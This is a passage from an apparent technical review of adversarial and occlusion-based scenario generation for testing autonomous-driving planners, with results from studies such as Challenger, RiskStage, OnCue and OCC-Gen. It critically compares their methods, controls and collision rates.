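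The evidence for what caused a crash is strong in some cases. In one, the adversary pretended to change lanes in front of a parked police car, and Autoware then drove into the police car. According to the logs, Autoware had detected both vehicles but assigned the adversary's predicted turn to the police car. Without the adversary, Autoware stopped in time. In another case, the researchers traced a planner failure to a setting that switched off part of Autoware's braking logic. When they changed the setting and repeated the manoeuvre, the crash did not happen.

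The results by vehicle type show less clearly what role blocked views play. ACERO picked cars, SUVs and trucks at random. With no additional traffic, trucks accounted for 33 of 40 failures to follow the vehicle ahead safely, which would be expected if large vehicles hide more of the road. But with additional traffic and varied weather, trucks accounted for only 19 of 78.

Many of the failures also depended on precise conditions. When Song and colleagues replayed one manoeuvre of each type in 14 kinds of weather, the manoeuvres worked in 37 per cent of cases against openpilot and 23 per cent against Autoware. One manoeuvre required a wet road with the sun overhead, because the adversary emerged from a patch of glare. With random changes of up to 5 per cent in the adversary's commands, about a quarter of the replays succeeded. The faults are still real, but a developer who repeats a scenario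 once and sees no crash can't conclude that the fault is gone.

Autoware's tracking often missed pedestrians and cyclists. An adversary that chose its commands without using the safety margin exposed this fault about as often as ACERO's search did, but across all the rules it found violations less than half as often.

### Redrawing a recorded street

Driving models trained on real camera images may perform badly on CARLA's artificial ones, regardless of how other vehicles behave. Newer experiments therefore use two main techniques to re-render recordings of real streets with a vehicle moved or added.

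Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, shape and opacity, and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. To compute a pixel, the program sorts the blobs along the line of sight and blends them from front to back. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.8, it supplies 80 per cent of the pixel's colour, and a second blob with an opacity of 0.5 supplies half of the remaining 20 per cent. To move a vehicle, the program shifts and rotates its blobs, and the same blending hides whatever is now behind them.

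An inserted vehicle can still look wrong because its recorded colours include the light that fell on it at the time, so a car recorded in sunshine stays bright in the shade. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each inserted vehicle to the light around it and aligns its path with the map. Without the lighting adjustment, an angular measure of lighting error rose from 6.8 to 48.5 degrees. Without the path alignment, the average error in vehicle position rose from 5 to 48 centimetres, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

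A video generator draws the whole image from scratch. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) projects the lane markings and a box for each road user into every camera's view. A neural network then turns random noise into images that match this outline, using the previous frame as a guide to the weather and surroundings. The network fills in plausible detail, so it can produce streets and vehicles that the cameras never recorded, but it can also draw a vehicle badly or slightly out of place.

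Video generation is also slower. In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) needed 112 seconds of computing for each valid scenario with Gaussian splatting, and measured 1,247 seconds for Challenger, which generates video.

### Adversarial tests on redrawn images

In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) altered scenes from nuScenes and tested four end-to-end driving models that use six cameras. They chose a vehicle at random, generated possible paths for it with a diffusion model, and used a physical simulation to work out how the vehicle would follow them. The search favoured paths that stayed on the road and came close to the ego vehicle without hitting anything, and it repeatedly refined the best ones.

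Only the final scene was rendered as video, because rendering every candidate would have taken too much computation. The search therefore used neither the images nor the driving models. In the van scene, the search might push the van towards the ego vehicle, but nothing in it would favour positions where the van hides the crossing car.

The test was open loop, with three-second plans. The table gives the percentage of plans that led to a collision, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

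| Driving model | Original scenes, real images | Original scenes, redrawn | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.32 | 3.95 |
| VAD | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.05 |
| SparseDrive | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.67 |

The adversary raised the collision rate 7- to 19-fold compared with the redrawn original scenes. In one crash, UniAD wrongly predicted that a vehicle overtaking on the right would turn right, and did not give way. UniAD had evidently detected the vehicle, so better detection would not have prevented the crash.

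However, Challenger's adversarial vehicles often drove implausibly. Xie and colleagues estimated that 41.9 per cent of them exceeded an acceleration of 9.43 m/s² at some point, a limit taken from braking tests of real tyres, compared with 3.3 per cent for their own method. These estimates are imprecise because they calculated acceleration from positions half a second apart, but the difference is large.

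*Driving in Corner Case* closed the loop. Geng and colleagues ran UniAD and VAD in 500 stretches of recorded traffic from Waymo, a company that operates self-driving taxis. MetaDrive moved the vehicles, and the video generator turned each new situation into camera images. Each test had two runs. In the first, under log replay, the program noted the ego vehicle's path. A prediction model then proposed 32 possible paths for the adversary, and the program gave each one a score:

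score = probability × (earliness of collision)^a × exp(−b × jerk)

Here a and b are weights. Earliness is 1 for a collision at the first time step and shrinks by a constant factor with each later step. For example, if that factor is 0.9, a is 1 and jerk is negligible, a path with a probability of 0.30 that hits the ego vehicle at step 20 scores 0.041. A path with a probability of 0.05 that hits it at step 5 scores 0.033, so the program picks the more probable path. The adversary follows the chosen path in the second run.

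| Result | UniAD, no adversary | UniAD, adversary | VAD, no adversary | VAD, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretches completed (%) | 87 | 40 | 81 | 41 |
| Driving score (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

Both models drove on generated images with and without the adversary, so general flaws in the images cannot explain the whole difference. But the adversary did not react to the ego vehicle in the second run, and the researchers did not check which collisions the ego vehicle could have avoided, so some of the failed stretches may have been impossible for any driver.

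*RiskStage* checks more carefully whether a crash is avoidable. The program inserts an extra vehicle into a nuScenes scene and keeps the result only if the ego vehicle would crash by driving as it did in the recording, but could avoid the crash through some combination of braking, accelerating and moving sideways. The check accounts for the road edges and surrounding traffic. When Xie and colleagues let the search ignore these surroundings, it found no way for the ego vehicle to avoid a crash in 15 per cent of the conflicts it produced. With the surroundings included, this fell to 1 per cent, and the final check removed those cases.

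In an open-loop test with three-second plans, UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive had collision rates of 19 to 20 per cent on the adversarial set and about 2 per cent on the original set. The adversarial set contained 119 altered scenes and 31 unaltered ones, so the rate in the altered scenes alone was probably somewhat higher.

These rates are far above Challenger's, but the recorded path always ends in a crash in *RiskStage*, whereas it always remains safe in Challenger, as in AdvSim. Driving models learn largely by imitating recorded drivers, so one that copied the human driver perfectly would pass every Challenger scene and crash in every *RiskStage* scene. Scenes like those in *RiskStage* are therefore better for testing whether a model can depart from the driving it learned to imitate.

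Xie and colleagues also retrained the models on altered scenes. Retraining on redrawn images could help a model just by getting it used to such images, so they retrained a second copy only on redrawn versions of the original scenes. The table shows the percentage collision rates on the adversarial set.

| Model | Before retraining | Redrawn original scenes only | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|
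| UniAD | 19.5 | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| VAD | 20.4 | 21.4 | 19.5 |
| DiffusionDrive | 18.8 | 19.1 | 16.7 |

Getting used to the images made little difference, which suggests that the altered traffic accounts for most of the improvement. The improvement was modest, however, as VAD gained less than one percentage point over its original version. The researchers also retrained each model only once per mixture of data, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

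All three models did best in the open-loop adversarial test when every training sample came from the adversarial set, but they did best with a smaller share in a closed-loop test. That test used ten reconstructed scenes without an added adversary. UniAD's driving score was highest, at 0.413, when a quarter of the training samples came from the adversarial set, compared with 0.331 after retraining on redrawn original scenes. The other two models did best with half. Ten scenes are too few to settle the right mixture, and no closed-loop test used the adversarial scenes.

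### Errors that come from the rendering

A system that crashes on redrawn images may have failed because the images were poor. Researchers often assess image quality with a statistical distance between real and generated images, such as the Fréchet inception distance, which measures general resemblance. Geng and colleagues' generator did better than two earlier ones by this measure. They describe the gap between real and generated images as minimal on most of their recognition measures, but UniAD's accuracy at detecting road users fell by half, from 37.9 on real images to 18.5 on generated ones. In the *AETHER* experiments, the detection score fell by about 30 per cent with the best rendering method.

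UniAD nevertheless completed 87 per cent of the stretches when there was no adversary, so it can evidently make many recognition errors in ordinary traffic without failing. Some of those errors may cause a crash when another vehicle cuts in. This limits the usual control, which tests the system on redrawn original scenes. Challenger's redrawn scenes barely raised UniAD's collision rate, but that doesn't establish that rendering errors are also harmless when there is an adversary.

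Suppose poor rendering makes a model miss a nearby vehicle in an additional 10 per cent of cases. If 1 in 100 of these misses leads to a collision in ordinary traffic, the collision rate in the control rises by 0.1 percentage points. If half of them lead to a collision in adversarial scenes, the rate there rises by 5 points, which is more than UniAD's total collision rate in Challenger. The control therefore can't rule out a large effect of rendering in adversarial scenes, though the UniAD failure described above shows that rendering doesn't explain every crash.

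The adversarial scenes may also be harder to draw. Xu and colleagues found that the appearance of vehicles was slightly less consistent in them than in the redrawn original scenes, and attributed this to the aggressive movements.

DecoupleGS provides a more direct measure because it compares a driving model's plans. Li and colleagues gave UniAD real images, then renderings of the same scenes from four simulators.

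| Input | Average error of the planned path (m) | Minimum time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.76 | 3.5 |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 | 3.3 |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 | 2.8 |
| OASim | 1.02 | 2.9 |
| RealEngine | 1.15 | 2.4 |

The traffic was the same in every row, but the choice of simulator shortened the time to collision by 0.2 to 1.1 seconds. Poor rendering can therefore make a driving system look more dangerous than it is. These are averages, so a few scenes could have large errors even with DecoupleGS, where the difference was small.

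The same researchers report higher closed-loop driving scores in DecoupleGS (0.88) than in OASim (0.75) or RealEngine (0.68), and treat this as a sign of the simulator's quality. This is weak evidence, because a simulator can also produce high scores by making driving too easy, and they had no closed-loop result from a real road for comparison. In another test, UniAD's driving score fell from 0.73 in the easiest scenarios to 0.20 in the hardest. The hardest scenarios combined dense traffic, difficult lighting and sudden cut-ins, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the adversarial driving and how much from the lighting.

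All these comparisons share a gap, because a tester can compare a redrawn original scene with the real photograph, but no photograph exists of the van in a place where it never stood. A partial solution is to remove a vehicle from a recorded scene, reinsert it in the same place and compare the result with the recording, as Li and colleagues did to check the lighting. Running a detector on the reinserted vehicles would show whether insertion itself makes them harder to detect, but only for positions that occurred in real traffic.

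Testers can also check whether each crash followed a missed detection. In one closed-loop example from *RiskStage*, a vehicle crossed in front of UniAD. Both retrained versions of UniAD detected the vehicle, but the one retrained only on redrawn original scenes kept going and hit it, while the one retrained partly on the adversarial set gave way. The rendering was good enough for detection in both runs, so the first version most likely failed in prediction or planning. If researchers reported whether the system had detected the other vehicle in every collision, readers could tell how many crashes a rendering error might explain. Track tests would still be needed to show that the results agree with real cars.

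### The same search with and without sensors

To measure what recognition adds to an adversarial test, a researcher would run the same search on the same planner twice, once with true positions and once with sensor data. None of these experiments does this, and apparently no published study does either.

In *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a single scenario generator in CARLA to test four driving programs with different inputs. PDM-Lite reads the state of the traffic from the simulator, PlanT receives a list of objects, and UniAD and VAD use cameras. When the generator steered its vehicle towards collisions, the collision rate rose for all four. PDM-Lite's rate rose from 5.7 to 20.8 per kilometre, even though it had exact information about the traffic.

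But the four programs also plan differently. In a separate comparison of driving ability, PDM-Lite scored 95.6 out of 100, VAD 78.8, UniAD 76.1 and PlanT 53.2. PlanT did worst even though it did not have to recognise anything, so a difference between two of these programs is weak evidence about the effect of recognition.

Separate studies have tested Autoware with and without its own recognition. Liu and colleagues gave it true positions and estimated crashes per mile, while ACERO ran it with its own recognition and counted violations per search. The studies also used different adversaries and roads. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* runs each scenario with and without recognition errors, but the errors are artificial.

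A paired experiment would need a modular system such as Autoware or Apollo, whose planner can accept either kind of input. The researcher could replay every failure from each search with the other input. If a crash happened with both, the planner would be the most likely cause. If it happened only with sensor data, the cause would be recognition or rendering, and the detection logs could help show which. Crashes that happened only with true positions would resemble the earlier braking example, in which late detection happened to prevent the collision. Each scenario would need several repetitions, because ACERO's results show that small changes can make a failure disappear.

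## Experiments with hidden road users

A test with a visibility rule avoids rendering and detection errors because the planner receives exact positions for the road users in view. A tester can also rerun the same encounter with the blocking vehicle made transparent and see whether the planner still crashes, which is hard to do on a real street.

### How ray casting decides what is visible

To check whether a road user is visible, researchers trace straight lines, called rays, and choose how many must reach it. In *I Know You Can't See Me*, Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2021) use a grid of 10-centimetre cells and count a vehicle as hidden if fewer than three rays hit it. They send more rays towards nearby vehicles because human drivers pay more attention to those. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) draw five rays from a sensor 2.3 metres above the road to the centre and corners of the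 road user. One clear ray within 80 metres is enough, but the road user must stay visible for three frames in a row, a tenth of a second apart.

In the van scene, suppose the side of the van is 2 metres to the right of the sensor's line of travel, and the hidden car will cross 5 metres beyond the front of the van. When the sensor is D metres from the crossing point, the ray that just clears the van's front corner meets the car's path at

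2 × D / (D − 5) metres

from the line of travel. At 30 metres from the crossing point, this is 2.4 metres, so the sensor can see the car only once its bonnet is almost in the ego vehicle's lane. At 15 metres it is 3.0 metres, and at 10 metres it is 4.0. If the van stood half a metre further from the lane, the sensor would have the 3.0-metre view at 30 metres instead of 15. An adversary that controls where the van stops therefore has a lot of influence over how much warning the planner gets.

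### Drivers who play different games

Some planners treat traffic as a game in which each driver chooses among manoeuvres, such as waiting or turning, and values both safety and progress. The planner looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no driver would do better by changing only their own. This assumes that every driver knows who the other players are. If a lorry hides two drivers from each other, each solves a game that leaves out the other.

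Kahn and colleagues describe such situations with the theory of hypergames, which has several levels. At level 0, all drivers see one another and play the same game. At level 1, each driver plays a game that contains only the vehicles they can see. At level 2, a driver also knows that others may be playing a different game, and in this set-up only the self-driving vehicle has that knowledge. It can then calculate the dynamic occlusion risk, where "dynamic" means that a vehicle in traffic causes the blockage:

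risk = S(choices if all drivers saw one another) − S(choices based on what each driver sees)

S is the smallest gap between vehicles as they carry out their choices. Suppose a driver turning left would wait for an oncoming car if she could see it, leaving a gap of 5 metres. A lorry hides the car, so she turns and the two collide. The risk is 5 − 0 = 5 metres. If she would have waited for the lorry anyway, the blocked view doesn't change what she does, so both terms are 5 and the risk is zero.

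Dangerous blocked views are rare in recorded traffic, so Kahn and colleagues added vehicles to recordings from a busy Canadian junction. Their program tried positions along each lane, with speeds drawn from the recordings, and kept an added vehicle if it hid one driver from another. It then used the risk formula to select the situations that led to a collision. A final check removed cases in which the view cleared immediately and an emergency manoeuvre prevented the crash.

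Collisions rose from 2 in the original recordings to 80 after the insertions. Situations with a blocked view rose from 1,534 to 105,914, a 69-fold increase, although the paper's conclusion gives the gain as 10⁴. About one blocked view in 1,300 led to a collision after the insertions, compared with one in 767 before. Two collisions are too few for a reliable rate, but the method seems to have found more crashes by producing many more blocked views, not more dangerous ones.

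In 69 of the 80 collisions, a driver followed a left-turning vehicle across the junction without being able to see oncoming traffic. Once the two drivers could see each other, they had 0.5 to 3.0 seconds before impact, with a mean of 1.65. Kahn and colleagues compare this with mean human response times of 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, which leave almost no time to brake. An automated system can react faster, but the ego vehicle in the earlier braking example, which needs 26.25 metres to stop from 15 m/s, would still need 1.75 seconds.

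All the drivers in these collisions, including the one who stood in for the planner under test, ignored the space they could not see. The method therefore finds places where ignoring a blocked view is dangerous. A planner that slowed down there might avoid all 80 collisions.

In *Automated Generation of Dynamic Occlusion-Caused Collisions*, a thesis from the same laboratory, Dykhne (2024) extended the approach to many junctions. The method, OCC-Gen, inserts the conflicting vehicle as well as the one that blocks the view. It uses recorded traffic from nuPlan. The vehicles are controlled by PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that simulates several possible paths and follows the best. According to the University of Waterloo's *Generating Occlusion-Caused Collision Test Scenarios*, the method runs each scenario with and without the blocked view, and keeps only those in which the occlusion caused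 the collision. The project sorts blocked views into 23 patterns, based on how the two conflicting vehicles move and where the blocking vehicle is.

Running each scenario twice gives good evidence that the planner would have avoided the crash with a clear view, but it does not show whether the planner could have avoided it after the other vehicle appeared.

### Setting the moment when a hazard appears

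Ma and colleagues designed OnCue to control how much warning the ego vehicle gets. It inserts a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle into recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of road-user movements. Because planners reach a junction at different moments, OnCue defines its times relative to a reference vehicle, which follows the recorded route under the Intelligent Driver Model and reacts to the recorded traffic but not to the inserted road user.

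The exposure time is when the reference vehicle could first see the hidden road user, and the contact time is when the two would first touch. The reaction window is the difference between them:

W = contact time − exposure time

Suppose the reference vehicle reaches the crossing point in the van scene after 6 seconds, and the tester asks for a 2-second window. OnCue sets two timed waypoints for the hidden car, one where it comes into view at 4 seconds and one where it touches the reference vehicle at 6 seconds. Both times have to be fixed because a car that reached each waypoint a second late would still give a 2-second window but would meet different surrounding traffic.

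The program works backwards from the contact point to find the first place on the car's route that the reference vehicle could see at 4 seconds. It then looks for a hidden starting point from which the car can pass both waypoints at a plausible speed. A neural network trained on recorded traffic proposes 64 paths from there. The program accepts a path only if the car stays hidden until exposure and the window is within 0.2 seconds of the requested length.

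Changing the window also changes how fast the hidden road user moves. Suppose the reference vehicle is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 15 m/s. In the earlier geometry, the hidden car touches it when the hidden car's bonnet is 0.9 metres from the reference vehicle's line of travel. With a 2-second window, the bonnet comes into view 2.4 metres from that line and covers the remaining 1.5 metres at 0.75 m/s. With a 1-second window, it comes into view at 3.0 metres and covers 2.1 metres at 2.1 m/s. The shorter window gives less warning and makes the car faster, so a comparison between windows measures the combined effect.

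Among the accepted paths, 96.6 per cent of those for pedestrians, 95.5 per cent for cyclists and 90.1 per cent for vehicles reached both waypoints within 0.2 seconds of the requested times. Many requests failed before a path was accepted. Only 13.4 per cent of vehicle requests had a suitable hidden start, and about 5 per cent of all vehicle requests ended in an on-time path. The 33,648 recordings still produced 13,572 valid vehicle tests. Replaying the same recordings without an inserted road user produced three suitable conflicts.

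Ma and colleagues also adapted five existing adversarial generators, including CAT, and gave them OnCue's starting points. OnCue matched the requested time window in 92.8 per cent of 2,624 vehicle requests, while KING, the best of the others, matched it in 42.1 per cent. This comparison favours OnCue because none of the other generators accepts a requested time, and because it includes only requests for which OnCue had already found a valid path. Over all 6,054 vehicle requests with a hidden start in the same part of the data, OnCue matched the window in 40.2 per cent and KING in 27.3 per cent. On this larger set, OnCue's vehicle tests caused fewer PDM-Closed collisions than KING's (14.8 against 18.1 per cent). OnCue's advantage is therefore control over timing, and a tester who only wants collisions may do as well with another generator.

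### Could the crash still be avoided?

Unlike FREA and SaFeR, OnCue checks whether a crash is still avoidable once the danger comes into view. A program tries up to 1,316 manoeuvres for the reference vehicle, such as braking at up to 8.3 m/s², swerving or changing lane. It tries them first from the moment of exposure. If none works, it tries them from the earlier moment at which the road user would have become visible if the blocking vehicles were transparent. Each encounter then gets one of three main labels:

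- Reactive, if a manoeuvre that starts at exposure prevents the crash
- Anticipatory, if only a manoeuvre that starts earlier prevents it
- Unresolved, if the program finds no safe manoeuvre from either moment

The program has access to the future movements of all the other road users, which no real planner has. A Reactive label therefore shows that a safe action existed, but not that a planner could easily have chosen it. However, 412 of the 484 Reactive tests still had a safe manoeuvre when the response began 0.3 seconds after exposure, and 378 still had one when it began 0.5 seconds after.

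An Anticipatory label depends on how fast the reference vehicle was going, so it does not mean that no driver could have avoided the crash. When Ma and colleagues reduced that vehicle's desired speed by a fifth, fewer than 0.5 per cent of Reactive labels changed, but between a fifth and a half of Anticipatory labels did, nearly all to Reactive. The remedy in the encounters that became Reactive is to approach more slowly, as in the earlier example of a planner that limits its speed when its view shrinks to 15 metres.

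### What planners do with more time

To test the effect of the window, Ma and colleagues created three versions of each of 291 situations, with windows of 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The scene, the reference vehicle's motion, the contact point and the hidden road user's route stayed the same. They tested PDM-Closed, a learned planner called LatentDriver and a basic planner that follows the Intelligent Driver Model. The table gives the percentage of situations in which the ego vehicle hit the hidden road user.

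| Planner | Pedestrian, 1 s | Pedestrian, 3 s | Cyclist, 1 s | Cyclist, 3 s | Vehicle, 1 s | Vehicle, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 42.2 | 0 | 51.5 | 8.6 | 92.5 | 0 |
| PDM-Closed | 66.7 | 18.2 | 59.1 | 5.5 | 92.1 | 0 |
| LatentDriver | 88.6 | 95.5 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 93.7 |

Each row leaves out situations that the planner did not complete at every window, so the rows are not directly comparable. PDM-Closed clearly benefited from more time. Its cyclist collisions fell almost as much when the comparison included only situations with a Reactive label at every window, so the drop does not depend on cases where a short window made the collision unavoidable.

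LatentDriver crashed more often when it had more time, probably because it had sometimes avoided the short-window crash by getting past first. In 29 cyclist situations, it avoided a crash with a 1-second window but crashed with a 3-second one. In the 1-second versions of these situations, it was typically about a second ahead of the reference vehicle when the cyclist came into view. Its typical lead was only 0.15 seconds in the 104 cyclist situations where it crashed with both windows. With the 3-second window, its median peak braking in the 29 situations was zero, so it typically did not use the extra time to slow down.

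The difference in the hidden road user's speed may explain why being early no longer helped. A second before the planned contact, a slower cyclist is closer to the ego vehicle's path than a faster one. A tester who used only the 1-second window would have counted these 29 situations as successes, although they are weak evidence that LatentDriver can respond to a hidden cyclist.

### Missing information or a poor response

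Ma and colleagues ran each planner under two conditions. In masked runs, the simulator hid road users that were blocked from view by other vehicles. In unoccluded runs, the blocking vehicles were transparent but still solid, so the planner received information about those road users earlier but had to avoid the same obstacles. If a planner has fewer collisions in unoccluded runs, this suggests that missing information caused the additional collisions in masked runs. Any collisions that remain in unoccluded runs have another cause.

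The table shows the percentage of Anticipatory tests in which the ego vehicle hit the hidden road user. It includes two more cautious versions of the basic planner. One drives at 30 per cent of the usual desired speed, and the other adds hypothetical hidden road users near parked vehicles and crossing lanes and slows down for them.

| Planner | Pedestrian, masked | Pedestrian, unoccluded | Cyclist, masked | Cyclist, unoccluded | Vehicle, masked | Vehicle, unoccluded |
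|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100.0 | 7.2 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 100.0 | 3.7 |
| Slow | 11.6 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| Imagines hidden road users | 23.7 | 7.2 | 32.6 | 26.8 | 16.0 | 3.7 |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8 | 53.5 | 87.9 | 61.8 | 69.4 | 44.7 |
| LatentDriver | 73.9 | 73.9 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

The label's definition almost guarantees the basic planner's 100 per cent, because the planner drives much like the reference vehicle, for which the program had found no safe manoeuvre after exposure. The planner avoided most of the crashes when it could see through the blocking vehicles, so its main problem was missing information.

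Missing information explains only part of PDM-Closed's failures. In the pedestrian tests, a clear view reduced its collision rate by 30 percentage points, but the planner still hit the pedestrian in more than half of the tests. In the vehicle tests labelled Reactive, its collision rate was slightly higher with a clear view (38.2 per cent) than without one (34.9 per cent).

A clear view made no difference to LatentDriver's results in the Anticipatory tests. The researchers think this is because the model's input includes only road users within an area of 80 by 20 metres around the ego vehicle. A pedestrian can therefore be in plain view but missing from the input. The limited input area cannot fully explain the model's poor record, because retraining it with the same area later prevented many collisions in the Reactive tests.

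Some of the hidden road users stood still until the ego vehicle came near, so a planner that saw them earlier might drive differently and change when they set off. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the 247 affected tests with fixed departure times. In the cyclist tests with a Reactive label, PDM-Closed still crashed 7.9 percentage points more often without a clear view, a smaller effect than the Anticipatory results suggest.

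Of the two cautious planners, the one that planned for hidden road users crashed a little more often than the slow one in the vehicle tests, but covered a median of 49 metres in 4 seconds, compared with 37. In the pedestrian tests, it crashed twice as often as the slow one and covered only 17 metres, compared with 24. Planning for a pedestrian behind every parked vehicle evidently slowed it a good deal but did not make it cautious where these tests required it. Jia and Su (2026) instead trained a planner with a learned map of the risk in areas it cannot see, and report longer times to collision in Waymo scenes with blocked views.

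The labels also separate failures that OCC-Gen's filter groups together. Ma and colleagues applied the same filter to 515 of their own tests, keeping those in which PDM-Closed crashed with the blocked view but not with a clear one. A tester would attribute the 56 remaining failures to occlusion, but in 35 of them a safe manoeuvre was still available after exposure. Another 20 were labelled Anticipatory and one Unresolved.

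Occlusion contributed to the 35 failures, since a clear view would have prevented them. But the planner probably also has a fault, which a developer would miss by concluding that only better sensors could help. The evidence is not conclusive for each failure, because the label describes the reference vehicle's options. If PDM-Closed was going faster when the hidden road user came into view, the same manoeuvre might not have worked. Rerunning the search from PDM-Closed's own position and speed would show whether it could have avoided each failure.

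### Retraining on the safe manoeuvres

Each safe manoeuvre the program finds is also an example of how to respond. Ma and colleagues retrained LatentDriver on an equal mixture of these examples and ordinary recorded drives. As a control, they retrained a second copy on recorded drives alone for the same number of steps. The table covers tests from drives they had not used in training.

| Result | Original | Recorded drives only | Recorded drives and safe manoeuvres |
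|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the hidden road user, Reactive tests (%) | 73.3 | 78.4 | 23.7 |
| Completed a safe response, Reactive tests (%) | 8.1 | 6.5 | 37.8 |
| Arrived late or never set off the encounter, Reactive tests (%) | 0.2 | 11.1 | 28.6 |
| Hit another road user and was at fault, all tests (%) | 17.5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Distance in 8 seconds with no hidden road user (m) | 103.1 | 71.1 | 58.4 |

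The safe manoeuvres reduced collisions with the hidden road user by 54.8 percentage points compared with the control. They also slowed the ego vehicle, which covered 12.7 metres less in 8 seconds even when there was nobody to avoid. It more often arrived too late for the encounter to take place as planned.

To find out how much of the reduction in collisions slower driving alone could achieve, the researchers slowed the control model until it covered the same distance as the retrained one. The slowed model achieved about 57 per cent of the reduction. It still crashed 23.5 percentage points more often than the retrained model and rarely completed a safe response, so the retraining also taught the model something about when to brake.

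Ma and colleagues tested the retrained model on 148 encounters from the original recordings, without inserting a hidden road user. It came into contact with the other road user in 23.4 per cent of them, compared with 3.4 per cent for the control. Most of this difference was due to log replay, because the model often slowed down or stopped in front of recorded vehicles, which could not brake. When the researchers let these vehicles brake, its contact rate fell to 4.1 per cent.

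Replay did not account for all the contacts. PlanT, a second planner retrained in the same way, still had a contact rate of 11.3 per cent, against 1.4 per cent for its control, when the vehicles behind could brake but reacted to its movements a second late. In most of the rear-end contacts the researchers examined, PlanT had braked harder than the vehicle behind could. Such hesitation would also be a hazard on a real road.

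Leaving out the examples with transparent blocking vehicles made LatentDriver drive less hesitantly. It then covered 65.1 metres in 8 seconds and hit the hidden road user in 26.9 per cent of the Reactive tests, which seems a better balance between progress and collisions than the main version's.

### Searching for the worst hidden vehicle

OnCue inserts a hidden road user at a time the tester chooses. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) search for the most harmful vehicle that the ego vehicle has never seen. Their method, HC-MTS, first finds where such a vehicle could be. A position behind the van is possible only if a vehicle could have got there without crossing space that the ego vehicle had seen to be empty. The program therefore traces possible movements backwards, frame by frame, and discards a position if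 every path it tries runs through visible empty space, another road user or an area off the road.

In eight Waymo scenes, checking 20 earlier frames instead of one removed an average of 18 per cent of the possible hidden positions. The reduction ranged from 5 to 35 per cent, depending on how much the ego vehicle's movement had revealed. A generator that uses only the current frame may therefore place some vehicles where the ego vehicle's earlier observations give good reason to rule them out. Driving on past such a place would be reasonable, but the test would count it as a failure.

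HC-MTS then searches for the most harmful path, allowing the ego vehicle to respond:

choose the hidden path that minimises (the best score the ego vehicle can achieve against it)

The score rewards progress and comfort and is minus infinity for a crash. In six scenes, the program found a hidden vehicle that would hit the ego vehicle on its planned path. All six crashes were avoidable, and the ego vehicle's best response scored between 85 and 96 out of 100. In the other two scenes, the limited search found no hidden vehicle that could cause a crash.

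"Avoidable" has a weaker meaning here than in a Reactive label. The program has access to the hidden vehicle's whole path when it chooses the ego vehicle's response, and Tan and colleagues describe no rule that delays the response until the hidden vehicle comes into view. Some of the six crashes might therefore count as Anticipatory in OnCue. The experiment also started from the recorded driver's path and tested no planner, so it shows how to find demanding encounters but not how any driving system would handle them.

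### Whether the blocked view reached the tested vehicle

An adversary can block the ego vehicle's line of sight without affecting the vehicle if the planner gets its information in some other way. ScenGE, presented in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the problem. It uses a language model to write a dangerous encounter in CARLA, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a lorry, then alters the paths of four background vehicles to make the encounter more dangerous. It optimises these paths to bring each vehicle close to the ego vehicle, keep its motion smooth and move it towards the line between the ego vehicle and the main adversary.

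The last part is meant to block the view, but a vehicle can also be at zero distance from that line when it is behind the ego vehicle or beyond the pedestrian, where it blocks nothing.

Three driving programs trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 82.0 per cent of the scenarios on average. The crash rate fell to 79.4 per cent without the part of the objective for blocking the view, and to 78.6 per cent without the part for bringing vehicles close, so blocking the view was no more important than proximity.

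Even the difference of 2.6 percentage points may be unrelated to vision, because the paper does not state what the three programs observe. The experiments used SafeBench, where some types of input bypass recognition. If the three programs used such inputs, they received the pedestrian's position throughout, and the background vehicles could only have made the crash more likely by taking up space.

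One system tested in ScenGE's scenarios, LMDrive, drives using cameras and lidar. Its driving score was 87.7 on ordinary routes, 83.7 with the main adversary alone and 80.4 with the altered background vehicles as well. The last drop is smaller than the reported variation in either score (4.7 and 5.5 points), so it could be due to chance. Testing whether the blocked view contributed would require running LMDrive again with the background vehicles in place but invisible to its sensors. OnCue's unoccluded runs provide this kind of control for planners that work from positions.

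### From a clear line of sight to detection

The visibility rules in these experiments are purely geometric. In OnCue, the planner gets a cyclist's exact position and speed if there is a clear ray to one corner of the cyclist. A real detector would probably need to see more of the cyclist and use several frames to estimate their speed. If that took half a second, a nominal 1-second window would leave the planner only half a second to act.

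The tests with delayed responses give some idea of the effect. When the response started half a second late, a safe manoeuvre still existed in 82 per cent of the Reactive pedestrian tests but only 66 per cent of the vehicle tests. These figures are for the best manoeuvre in the library. Actual planners would probably lose more opportunities, since PDM-Closed already missed many of those it had with exact positions.

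Log replay is the other main weakness. In the generator comparison, the inserted vehicle overlapped with recorded traffic at some point in 46 per cent of OnCue's vehicle paths. Ma and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 124 of 644 planner tests that had such overlaps. The pedestrian and cyclist results kept the same direction, but only 6 of the 31 Anticipatory vehicle tests remained, so the vehicle results in that category are much less certain.

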